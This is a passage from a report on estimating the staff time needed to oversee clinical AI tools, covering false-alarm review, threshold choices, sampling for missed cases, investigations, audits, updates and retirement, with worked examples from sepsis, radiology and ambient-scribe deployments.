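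For the count by patient, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score of the entire stay. There were six false alerts for every true one, and the AUC was 0.86. For the count by prediction, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, every hour, and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. This gave 24 false alerts for every true one and lowered the AUC to 0.62.

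Counting by patient makes the model look better for two reasons. If a patient sets off alerts on Monday and Tuesday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the early alerts drop out of the count. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave quickly. Their median stay at Tufts was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so they had little time to set off a false alarm.

Neither ratio is the number of messages a nurse would receive, because the hourly check can count one high score more than once and a real hospital would probably not send a message each time. Tufts also used the general version of the model, which had not been tuned to its patients. Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning would improve the results.

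The right unit depends on what makes somebody do some work. If a nurse reviews each flagged patient once and puts them on a watch list, the estimator should count patients. If every pop-up needs a response, the estimator should count pop-ups, which adds a term to the formula:

Hours of review = cases × share flagged × alerts per flagged case × minutes per review ÷ 60

*Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that an automated sepsis alert went off 895 times for 406 patients in three months at a children's intensive care unit in Michigan. That is 2.2 alerts per flagged patient. Repeats made up 54 percent of the alerts, and an estimate based on the number of patients would have missed them. A repeat may take less time than a first alert if the same nurse is still on duty, so it is worth timing the two separately.

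Changing the time limit for counting an alert as true also changes the false alarm rate, but not the amount of review work. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the first version of Epic's model in two Houston emergency departments. The model flagged 7,183 of 145,885 encounters in 2023, or about 20 a day. Its PPV was 7.6 percent if sepsis had to begin within six hours and 31.4 percent if it could occur at any time in the stay.

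A true alert can also be useless. For half of the Houston patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun. A nurse who reviews such an alert may find that the doctor is already treating the patient. That alert still counts as a success in the PPV, although reviewing it achieved no more than reviewing a false alarm.

### Silencing repeat alerts

A common way to reduce alerts is to silence a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. If the children's unit had silenced every repeat alert, it would have avoided 486 of the 895 alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence at their four health systems and found that it substantially reduced the number of alerts. The PPV stayed low, so most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

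At Tufts, the same eight-hour rule lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms blocked useful later alerts. In the first two hours after arrival, 13.6 percent of scores were high enough for an alert, compared with 1.7 to 2.9 percent after that. Nearly three quarters of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission. A patient who sets off a false alarm at ten in the morning can therefore deteriorate at three in the afternoon without another alert, because the rule suppresses alerts until six.

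How much this matters depends on what the nurse does after the first alert. A nurse who takes the silence as reassurance, instead of continuing to check the patient, may miss the change. The first version of Duke's Sepsis Watch app had a 12-hour "snooze" that removed patients from the screen. Sendak and colleagues report that the team dropped the snooze in the second version to keep every patient visible, and used separate lists for patients a nurse had already screened and patients who needed monitoring.

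Another approach is to group alerts that belong to the same episode. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* tested this by replaying patient records through a model that predicts deterioration. At a sensitivity of 90 percent, the model raised about 12 alerts for each true one, and grouping them cut the total roughly tenfold. The model still flagged 99 percent of the stays in which a patient deteriorated. This is more encouraging than the Tufts result, but a stay counts as flagged even if the useful alert arrives late. A hospital comparing silencing rules should count both the alerts each rule removes and the patients who get an alert in the hours before they deteriorate.

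### Moving the threshold

The threshold is the score at which the system sends an alert. Raising it reduces review hours but increases missed cases. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, give enough detail to quantify this tradeoff. They ran the second version of Epic's model silently at the nine Mass General Brigham hospitals for over five months in 2024. Of 198,494 encounters, 5,832 involved sepsis.

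They considered a threshold of 9 the best statistical balance between sensitivity and specificity. It flagged 21.2 percent of encounters and 82.4 percent of sepsis cases, with a PPV of 11.4 percent. A higher threshold had a sensitivity of 60 percent and a PPV of 20 percent. The table estimates the staff time needed for reviews, assuming each takes five minutes.

| | Threshold of 9 | Threshold with 60% sensitivity |
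|---|---|---|
| Encounters flagged | 42,100 | 17,500 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 4,810 | 3,500 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 1,030 | 2,330 |
| Hours of review | 3,510 | 1,460 |

Choosing the higher threshold would save about 2,050 hours but miss about 1,300 more cases. Each extra case found at the lower threshold takes about 19 reviews, or 94 minutes, while the average for all cases found at that threshold is just under nine reviews, or 44 minutes. A manager choosing between two thresholds should use the number of extra reviews per extra case, because the average understates the time needed to find the extra cases.

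The same trade-off occurs with other conditions. A model in *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* predicts which hospital patients will fall. At its default threshold, it identified about 16 percent of those who fell, and 81 percent of its alerts were true. At a much lower threshold, it identified 67 percent of them, but it produced 9,139 alerts, of which 15.9 percent were true. The trade-off also occurs without AI. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* examined a simple score based on vital signs on a 24-bed ward for older patients. Every ten days, a more sensitive trigger would detect one additional event but raise about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false.

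Whether finding a case is worth 94 minutes depends on whether the alert changes the patient's treatment. If doctors already suspect sepsis, the alert adds nothing, but if it brings treatment forward by several hours, it could save a life. Doctors may also catch cases that the model misses. Sepsis alerts in general do seem to help. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19 percent lower with an alert system. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* (Westphal, Pereira and colleagues, 2018) reports that at a hospital in Joinville, Brazil, the median time from triage to diagnosis fell from over 19 hours to just over two once automatic alerts went to the hospital's telephone service. Other things may have changed over the years compared, and the time had already fallen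 to under 13 hours when staff searched for cases by hand.

A higher PPV does not always mean less work. Dutta and colleagues found the best balance at a threshold of 18 for patients admitted through Mass General Brigham's emergency departments, 10 percent of whom had sepsis. The PPV there was 19.5 percent, above the 11.4 percent for all patients, but the model flagged more than a third of the emergency admissions.

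Some hospitals start with the time their staff have and set the alert threshold to fit it. At Duke, the team had agreed on a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour for one nurse. Sendak and colleagues chose the threshold based on both the PPV and the number of alerts, and clinical leaders then checked it by reviewing 50 high-risk cases. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 article on AI in intensive care, recommends agreeing on an "alert budget" with clinical staff before anyone trains the model. In its example, the software scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day. If 5 percent of the 120 daily scores lead to an alert, staff receive six alerts a day. If they will accept only two, the share has to fall to 1.7 percent.

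The workload formula can be turned round in the same way:

Highest share flagged = hours available × 60 ÷ (cases × minutes per review)

Michigan had about 270 encounters a day. If nurses could spend two hours a day on reviews and each took five minutes, they could handle 24 alerts, or 9 percent of encounters. At 60 percent sensitivity, the model would flag 19 percent, more than twice as many. The hospital would have to find more nursing time, accept a lower sensitivity or shorten the reviews.

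Daily averages can also hide busy periods. Fifty alerts a day is about two an hour, well within Duke's limit for one nurse. But Wong and colleagues found that alerts were most frequent just after admission, so they would bunch up when many patients arrive together. That is also when nurses and doctors have the least time. Staffing estimates should use the number of alerts in the busiest hours.

### Interruptions, extra tests and alert fatigue

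A three-minute call can take up more than three minutes of a doctor's time, because it interrupts other work. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven emergency physicians and eight rapid response nurses about Sepsis Watch. One physician described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow", especially when it brought no new information. Another said that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call an hour later, because the model treated the order as a sign of sepsis. The doctor had already considered sepsis by then.

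The nurses adapted by saving up several patients for one call and by not ringing just before a shift change. If the doctor was busy resuscitating someone, the nurses might have to wait an hour or two and try again. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring calls about patients for whom the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. None of the interviewees estimated how long it took to return to what they had been doing before an interruption. An estimator could add a minute or two per interruption and label it as an assumption, or ask an observer to time it.

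Extra tests cost money as well as time. Some of the Duke physicians said they ordered tests sooner after an alert even when they did not trust it. If one in ten of Michigan's 5,320 false alarms led to a blood culture the patient would not otherwise have had, that would be about 530 unnecessary cultures in four months. The one-in-ten rate is invented, but a hospital could find its own by comparing orders for similar patients before and after the system goes live. Dutta and colleagues warn that alerts based on the score alone could also lead clinicians to overtreat the many patients who never develop sepsis.

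Economic evaluations can leave out the cost of responding to false alarms. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) assessed a Korean system that predicts deaths in intensive care. It estimated that the system would cost about US$6,200 for each additional year of life in full health, well below the study's US$29,600 limit for good value. The study's model assumes that clinicians reassess patients after a false alarm, but it assigns no separate cost to the chart review, bedside check, tests or treatment. It does include about US$890 per monitored admission, a figure from the developer, for running the system and fitting it into the ward's routine. The system may still be good value, but the study cannot show how much false alarms would change the result.

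Alert fatigue, also called alarm fatigue, makes the cost harder to measure. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites research in which staff ignored as many as 96 percent of alerts, and another study in which a critical care patient generated about 100 alerts a day. The five-second average in the table above probably reflects staff clicking past alerts they ignore. A hospital that timed its alerts through software logs would see the time per alert fall as fatigue set in, and could mistake this for efficiency, even though staff would be more likely to dismiss a true alert.

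Ignoring an alert also takes time if it keeps coming back. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* measured a pop-up that asked cancer clinic staff to screen patients for tobacco use. It appeared an average of 2.7 times before anyone completed it. Staff spent 52 seconds per visit postponing it, about as long as the 53 seconds it took to complete.

Radiologists cannot skip a falsely flagged scan, but false alarms may affect their confidence. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists at a national practice that used a brain-bleed detector. Only 18.5 percent thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 30.8 percent said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. A few also mentioned extra consultations with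 colleagues, which would not show up in the reading time for the original scan. About a third agreed that the time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits, while 35.4 percent said the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift. The survey was voluntary, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer, and it recorded opinions about time instead of measuring it.

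## Estimating the work of finding and investigating misses

Staff can count false alarms as they review alerts, but to count misses, someone has to search the unflagged cases or wait for later diagnoses. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, staff review about two alerts for each true case. To find the 20 misses, someone would have to review 830 unflagged patients, or about 42 for each miss.

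Misses add little reading time when they happen. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* summarises a study in which radiologists took a median of 1 minute 5 seconds longer over scans with a bleed that the AI had failed to flag. The brain-bleed detector at the teleradiology practice would miss about 66 bleeds per 10,000 scans, so the extra reading would take little more than an hour, compared with at least 13 hours for its false alarms. Nearly all the labour goes into looking for misses afterwards, which a hospital can choose not to do.

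### Sampling unflagged cases

The most direct method is to draw unflagged cases at random and have a clinician read each chart. The standard formula for the size of the sample is:

n = z²p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here n is the number of charts, p is the expected miss rate and d is the margin of error. The value of z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The miss rate in this formula is the share of unflagged cases that have the condition, which is much lower than the share of ill patients the system misses. For a miss rate of 2 percent, measured to within half a percentage point:

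n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005² = 3,012

At an assumed ten minutes a chart, that is about 500 hours.

A miss rate of 2 percent is realistic. In the study of Epic's sepsis model by Wong and colleagues, between 1 and 3 percent of unflagged encounters involved sepsis, with 2 percent at Michigan. Michigan had about 26,500 unflagged encounters in four months, and roughly 540 of them were misses. The table gives the work needed for three margins of error, and what the hospital could learn from each about the model's sensitivity if it already knew its number of true alerts.

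| Margin of error | Charts | Hours at ten minutes each | Resulting range for Michigan's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 753 | 125 | 50–75% |
| 0.5 points | 3,012 | 502 | 55–67% |
| 0.25 points | 12,048 | 2,008 | 57–63% |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of charts to review. The formula assumes a very large pool of cases, but Michigan has only 26,500 to draw from, so it could reach the half-point margin with about 2,700 charts. Reviewing them would still take nearly as long as reviewing all 6,125 flagged encounters at five minutes each, and it could easily fail to detect a drop of several points in sensitivity.

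Small samples often contain no misses. If a reviewer finds none in n charts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ n for the true miss rate, with 95 percent confidence. This is because the chance of finding no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true rate, and that chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 ÷ n. Fifty charts without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 6 percent, and 300 charts with a rate of up to 1 percent. If the true rate is 2 percent, a sample of 50 will contain no misses 36 percent of the time, so a clean result from a small audit is weak evidence of a low miss rate.

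Stratified sampling reduces the work by sampling more heavily from groups where misses are likely. Suppose a fifth of the unflagged patients scored just below the alert threshold and 8 percent of them have the condition, while the rate among the rest is 0.5 percent. The overall rate is still 2 percent. The best split, about 920 charts from the near-threshold group and 960 from the rest, gives the same half-point margin with 1,880 charts instead of 3,012, saving nearly 190 hours. It would also find about 79 misses instead of 60, giving investigators more cases to learn from.

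The analyst then has to weight each group's rate by its share of patients. Dividing 79 by 1,880 would give a miss rate of 4.2 percent, more than double the true rate. The hospital also needs a reasonable idea of where the misses are before it starts. It can't skip the low-scoring group, which in this example contains a fifth of them.

An eye-screening programme in India has kept up random sampling for years. Aravind Eye Hospitals uses an AI system from Google and its sister company Verily to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) started with a random draw of about 400 images each quarter from all uses of the system, flagged or not. Three ophthalmologists graded each image. Only 146 of the 4,537 images from Aravind, or one in 31, showed severe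 disease. Brant and colleagues call the process costly. Three gradings per image come to about 13,600 gradings, which would take specialists about 450 hours at an assumed two minutes each.

The system would have referred all 146 patients to an ophthalmologist. By the rule of three, the true share of severe cases it fails to refer could be as high as 2 percent. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease, and 2 percent of that number is about 440. The system failed to refer 3.7 percent of a wider category that includes swelling at the centre of the retina. The study also left out images on which the graders did not reach a consensus, and the graders could not assess the severity of retinopathy in another 13 percent. These images are probably harder than average, so the real miss rate may be higher.

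### Using existing reports

A hospital can save much of this labour by comparing the AI's results with reports that doctors have already written. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed ten radiologists in Europe and six in the United States between April and June 2024. Manual comparison with past reports was the most common method the radiologists described, though they had mostly used it in evaluations before launch. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI at the time, because many of their projects had not yet reached routine use.

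The radiologists mentioned lack of time and resources more than any other difficulty. Some had hours set aside for AI in their job plans, while one had done the work unpaid and without any recognised time. Chow and colleagues had looked for radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so radiologists in general may well have done less. The researchers cite a 2022 European survey in which 58.4 percent of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnoses with the radiologists'.

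One American radiologist used language software to extract the diagnosis from each report and list the cases where it disagreed with the AI, so that people only had to read those. Other interviewees doubted that such software could be trusted with ambiguous reports. In another participant's department, radiologists added a structured code to every chest X-ray report. The codes make the comparison easier, but radiologists then do some of the work while reporting, where nobody is likely to count it as oversight.

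Checking only disagreements can save a lot of reading. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covered 3,902 head scans, each read by two radiologists and three AI products. All five readings were negative for 3,517 scans, so only the other 385, a tenth of the total, went to adjudication. The adjudicators confirmed 176 bleeds, including eight that both radiologists had missed. This method would not have found a bleed that all five readings missed. Reading 300 of the unanimous negatives without finding a bleed would have put an upper limit on such misses of about 1 percent of the unanimous negatives, or 35 scans.

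Routine reports are also an imperfect standard for checking the AI. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* compared both with a separate reference standard. Of 197 scans that showed bleeding, the reports missed 8.1 percent and the AI missed 4.1 percent. A hospital that checked the AI only against the reports would have counted some of the AI's correct flags as false alarms and could not have identified the bleeds that both missed.

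Automatic counts from health records have a similar weakness. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that depends on doctors' orders. Once somebody has written and checked the rules, applying them to each patient takes almost no work. But a patient whose infection neither the model nor the doctors suspected would not count as a miss.

The number of misses also depends on how a miss is defined. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the hospital counted them all as misses, the model's sensitivity there would be 42 percent instead of 60. An alert might not have helped them, but the hospital has to decide whether to count them as misses before chart review starts.

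### Waiting for later diagnoses

A later diagnosis reveals some misses. In breast screening, an interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compares interval cancer rates for AI-supported screening and standard reading by two radiologists in a Swedish trial. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without.

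Linking screening results to later diagnoses takes far less labour than rereading 106,000 women's mammograms, but it takes a long time. The team had already published results on cancer detection and radiologists' workload, but according to Lund University it could not assess the missed cancers until two years of follow-up ended in December 2025. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's system in England's National Health Service, used 39 months of follow-up. By the time follow-up ends, the supplier may have replaced the software, so the miss rate may describe a version no longer in use.

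A later diagnosis does not always mean that the system missed something, because the disease may have developed after the screening. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 women with interval cancers in Switzerland. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 37 and nothing abnormal in the other 82. Counting all 119 as misses would have more than tripled the number of misses, so an estimate of labour should include specialist time for this review.

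### Asking staff to report misses

Staff reports are quicker and can include details that a database lacks. The radiologists in Chow and colleagues' study described several ways to collect them, such as a shared folder for problem scans and a QR code that opened a feedback form. A local AI lead then reviewed the cases in time set aside for this, explained the errors to colleagues and reported them to the supplier.

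Reports of misses are better for finding cases to investigate than for estimating a rate, because their number depends on who notices a miss and takes the trouble to report it. Some departments put a button on the screen for radiologists to agree or disagree with the AI. One interviewee pointed out that some people never click it, and that those who do tend to click more for errors than for correct results. Another objected that the button adds work to a product sold to reduce it. If a click takes three seconds, 10,000 scans would need about eight hours of clicking, and the result would still be biased.

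### The mortality model at Penn Medicine

The University of Pennsylvania's model for cancer patients is easier to check than most, because a hospital can look up deaths without reading charts. The model scores patients on the Thursday before each appointment. If the estimated risk of dying within 180 days is above 10 percent, the doctor gets a prompt to discuss the patient's wishes. In a trial that began in 2019, the prompts included a text message on the morning of the appointment, according to *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*.

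Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, found that the model's sensitivity fell from 58.8 percent in the 14 months before the pandemic to 42.3 percent in June to December 2020. That drop is more than twice the 7-point decline cited earlier from KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. The 7-point figure appears to be the fall in the share of appointments flagged as high-risk, from 35.0 to 28.2 percent.

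A rough calculation fits Parikh's estimate of hundreds of missed prompts. The clinics saw 21,961 patients in the later period, and patients died within six months of 6.4 percent of appointments. If the same share of patients died, a 16.5-percentage-point fall in sensitivity would leave about 230 more of those who died unflagged. Some doctors would have had the conversation without a prompt, so the number of missed conversations may be lower.

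The likely cause was missing data. During the pandemic, more patients had appointments by phone or video, and the share of appointments with no recent laboratory tests rose from 17.7 to 24.1 percent. The average predicted risk was 1.5 percent for appointments without recent tests and 14.0 percent for those with them. Patients who go without tests may well be healthier on average, but a very ill patient who had not been tested could also get a low score. A sample concentrated just below the 10 percent threshold would have included few such patients. Treating patients without recent tests as a separate group would have been better.

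Someone who checked only the model's overall discrimination (which the AUC measures) and calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk) could also have missed the problem. The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports no marked decline in either.

A much smaller decline can affect more people in a larger health system. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify patients likely to die or be hospitalised within 90 days. Its sensitivity fell from 50.2 to 48.0 percent early in the pandemic. They estimated that the model flagged 3,534 fewer of the veterans who went on to die or be hospitalised, although the margin of error includes no change.

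### Investigating one miss

Suppose a Penn oncologist reports that a patient died in October 2020 and that no prompt had appeared before the last appointment. An investigator would start by recovering the score from the preceding Thursday, the data behind it and the threshold in use at the time. That requires a stored copy of the inputs, because the patient's record now contains later results. The investigator would also check the message log, since the model may have flagged the patient correctly but the text message failed to arrive.

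If the score was 2 percent and the patient had no recent tests, an analyst could check whether the missing tests explain the low score by rerunning the model with plausible results and seeing whether the risk rises above 10 percent. A clinician would read the record to judge whether the decline was visible at the time and whether the miss changed the patient's care. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* includes this kind of follow-up for 11 brain bleeds that an AI tool missed. Ten were in the mildest category. Two of the patients died in hospital, one from a different kind of stroke 20 days after admission and the other from a complication of covid-19.

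Once the investigator has a probable cause, someone must search for similar cases. Penn had 16,354 appointments without recent tests between June and December 2020. Reading the records for them all at ten minutes each would take over 2,700 hours, so an analyst would first narrow the list to unflagged patients who died within 180 days. Finally, the investigator reports the findings to the hospital's AI committee, the clinicians and whoever maintains the model. Reporting can be slow with a commercial product. Radiologists told Chow and colleagues that privacy rules delayed sharing patient data with suppliers, and one said that nobody had defined an "AI adverse event" or how to report it.

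A serious case may lead to a root cause analysis, a formal investigation of why an incident happened. *How to perform a root cause analysis* recommends a team of four to six people who were not involved in the case, and says a typical investigation takes one to three months. At the children's hospital in *Creating a Defined Process*, the team holds one meeting to review the timeline and find gaps in care, and another to agree on what to change. Frontline staff, managers and safety specialists all attend, so a two-hour meeting of ten people would take 20 hours of staff time, not counting preparation.

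*Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 studies of hospital investigations into incidents such as falls and medication errors. Four of the studies reported the time spent, which ranged from 3 to 90 hours. Investigating an AI miss could take longer because it also needs someone who can retrieve and interpret the model's data, though good logs would shorten that part. The hospital investigations also led to an average of 3.7 recommendations each, which take further work to carry out.

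An estimator can combine the search and the investigations in one formula:

Hours spent on misses = charts sampled × minutes per chart ÷ 60 + misses investigated × hours per investigation

The sample of 3,012 charts would contain about 60 misses. Investigating them all at 3 to 90 hours each would take 180 to 5,400 hours, so most hospitals would have to choose which to investigate. If a clinician spent half an hour on each miss and a team fully investigated the three most serious, the total would be 540 to 800 hours, including the 500 hours of chart review.

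## Estimating the work of monitoring, updating and retiring a system

Many oversight tasks take about the same time whether a model scores a hundred patients a week or ten thousand. These include watching the dashboard, auditing the model, testing it again after a software change, resetting the alert threshold, rewriting the protocol, retraining staff and switching the system off. Dashboard checks and audits happen on a schedule, so their hours are fairly easy to forecast. Most of the other tasks follow a change in the software, the equipment or the ward's routine, so an estimator also has to guess how many changes will happen each year.

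A hospital that spends little on monitoring may not be doing it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review, cites a national sample in which only 58.1 percent of US hospitals monitored their AI after launch in 2024. Most of the hospitals that did monitor it had no continuous check for drift.

### The audit at Stanford

Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, recorded how long each task took in an audit of two models at Stanford Health Care in California. Both models estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year, so that doctors can discuss with patients the care they would want. One is from Epic and the other was built by Stanford. The team tested Epic's model in primary care and both models in inpatient oncology and hospital medicine.

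The 115 hours reported in the summary of Lu and colleagues' paper is the average per setting over eight to ten months. The three settings took 145, 88 and 111 hours, or 344 in total. About 40 of the 115 hours went into reworking code and presentations, and Lu and colleagues think a repeat would take 75 hours.

The audit saved time by asking clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care, rather than waiting to see which patients died. Each answer took a minute or two, and the clinicians spent about 21 hours answering across the three settings. Organising gifts of chocolate to encourage them took 48 hours, and processing and analysing the data took 143. Doubling the number of patients would add perhaps 20 hours of clinicians' time, so nearly all the labour in an audit like this is fixed.

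The audit found that Epic's model flagged only 27 percent of the oncology inpatients whose doctors would not have been surprised by their death, and none of the 13 Hispanic or Latino men in that group whose records gave their race as "Other". The 344 hours do not include continuous monitoring or any work to correct this weakness, such as choosing a lower threshold, estimating the extra reviews it would create and testing it.

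Because the audit compared the models with doctors' expectations, it cannot show which were closer to the truth. Much of the work was a pre-launch check, because primary care and inpatient oncology were still planning how to use a model. Using the 75-hour figure for a yearly audit of a model already in use is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable starting point.

### The template change at UW Health

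UW Health in Wisconsin introduced an ambient scribe to 20 clinicians in June 2024. Its standard note template had automatically listed every diagnosis the clinician entered during the visit, as a reminder to document each one. The team removed the list to simplify the template and relied on the AI's assessment and plan instead. Coding accuracy, or how well the diagnosis codes matched the note, then fell from 79 to 35 percent (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025, *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*).

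The template caused the problem, not the scribe. Some diagnoses in the notes were missing from the visit's diagnosis list. Others were listed without support in the note, which can lead an insurer to refuse payment.

UW Health found the drop by having people read the notes from 797 visits to 17 clinicians. The hospital also held weekly reviews and automatically compared three measures: use of the scribe, time spent on notes and work outside normal hours. In the four weeks around the template problem, the changes in all three were small enough to be due to chance, so a dashboard that tracked only these measures would probably have missed the fault.

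To restore accuracy, staff put the list of diagnoses back as self-updating text and retrained the clinicians. Accuracy returned to 80 percent. Afshar and colleagues do not report how long the redesign and training took, but they describe clinicians temporarily spending about 25 more minutes a day on notes while adjusting to a new template. If that rise was real and lasted ten working days, the 20 clinicians lost about 83 hours in total. An estimate for an update should include the users' time as well as the technicians'.

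Professional coders spent 598 hours checking documentation from UW Health's AI scribe by hand. If all of that work fell within the 15 weeks before the scribe's trial began, it equals one full-time coder for 20 clinicians. The hospital considered this unsustainable for the 66 clinicians in the trial and developed a language model to take over the checking. After the trial found that the scribe saved time, UW Health expanded to more than 600 licences, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds December 19, 2025* (2025). At the original rate, 600 clinicians would need 30 full-time coders.

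A much smaller sample would have caught a fall this large. The sample-size formula from the previous section gives 64 visits for an expected accuracy of 79 percent and a margin of error of 10 percentage points. The cost of checking that many every month can be set against the cost of leaving the fault undetected:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly sample | 64 visits × 10 minutes (assumed) × 12 months | 128 hours a year |
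| Visits using the scribe | About 550 a week × 65% | 360 a week |
| Extra visits with faulty coding | 360 × 44 percentage points, treating accuracy as a share of visits (assumed) | 160 a week |
| Time to correct them | 160 × 5 minutes (assumed) | 13 hours a week |

Suppose that staff would find the fault within four weeks by using the sample, but would otherwise find it only after six months, through refused insurance claims. Monitoring would then prevent 22 weeks of errors and save about 290 hours of correction. It would save as much staff time as it takes if a fault of this size occurred about once every two years.

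With 600 clinicians, the same sample would cover 30 times as many visits, while an undetected fault would create about 400 hours of corrections a week. Smaller declines take more work to find, since measuring accuracy to within 5 points requires a sample of 255 visits, or over 40 hours of work a month. The calculation also leaves out lost payments, and it would not suit a model like the one at Penn, because nobody can hold a missed conversation with a patient who has died.

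### Seventeen algorithms at Mayo Clinic

Mayo Clinic's radiology department uses 17 image-analysis algorithms that it developed itself, which run more than 10,000 times a week in total. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff divide the monitoring. Every day, software emails IT staff about failed runs or a shortage of memory. Anyone who notices a wrong result can submit a support ticket, and IT staff investigate the cause and report back. Every week, the algorithm team checks the number of runs, the failures and any changes in scanners or patients. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm for a steering committee and asks its users for feedback.

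Cook and colleagues do not give the hours, but their examples show what staff spend time on. One week, the team noticed that an algorithm for tracing nerve pathways in the brain had stopped running. They asked the scanner technologists and learned that the description of the scan had changed, so the software no longer identified which images to send. Staff ran the algorithm on request until the team updated the rules.

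Another fault took much longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, and each support ticket seemed to describe a different problem. Daily checks could show that a run had failed, but not why. The 2024 annual review traced many of the failures to the very large images and thin slices from a new type of CT scanner. Whenever the algorithm failed, specialists had to draw the outline from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. The team stopped sending those images to the algorithm and developed a new model for them.

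Monitoring time per run can also vary widely within one department. In Mayo's figures, one algorithm runs about three times a week and another 8,158 times. Assuming each takes 50 hours a year to monitor regardless of use, that is 19 minutes per run for the first and less than half a second for the second.

Even an organisation with its own AI team can underestimate this work. Mayo's chief AI officer said in August 2026 that maintenance costs for clinical AI had been "far higher" than expected (Diaz, 2026, *Mayo AI chief*).

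### Updates and retraining

A hospital may need to retest a model even when the model hasn't changed. *High Time for Pathology AI*, an article on AI for examining tissue samples, recommends assessing the effect of any change in scanners, staining, workflow, software or the model, and repeating the validation if necessary. Each update should also have a version record, approval from a responsible person, an audit trail and a plan for restoring the previous version. For a small software change, this paperwork could easily take longer than the change itself.

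The article recommends finding the cause of a decline before retraining the model. At UW Health, a new model would not have restored the missing list of diagnoses. Resetting a threshold also requires someone to estimate the new number of alerts, check that staff can handle them and revise the protocol. Skipping that estimate could add many hours of review, given how much the review hours at Mass General Brigham depended on the threshold.

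Retraining takes up trainers' time as well as users'. For the launch described in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, a health system gave 24 presentations and held 12 webinars and three sessions on customising the scribe's style. The webinars and customisation sessions drew only 25 participants in total, fewer than two per session on average. Few people came to the staffed support booths either, so the trainers visited the clinics. Assuming each session took two hours to prepare and deliver, the 39 sessions would have taken 78 hours of trainers' time, not counting the clinic visits. Training for a minor update should take less time, but preparing a session takes about as long for two people as for fifty.

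### Retiring a system

The chatbot at the government hospital in Southeast Asia, where department representatives kept the information up to date, shows how upkeep can lead to a system's withdrawal. Yeow, Cleland and colleagues (2026), in *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, call it ChatAI. Staff used it on their phones to look up rosters, drug information and guidelines. In an emergency department pilot, finding roster information took 5 to 10 seconds, down from two or three minutes. The hospital, which has about 2,000 beds, launched it more widely in December 2023 and bought 1,000 licences for its 6,000 staff.

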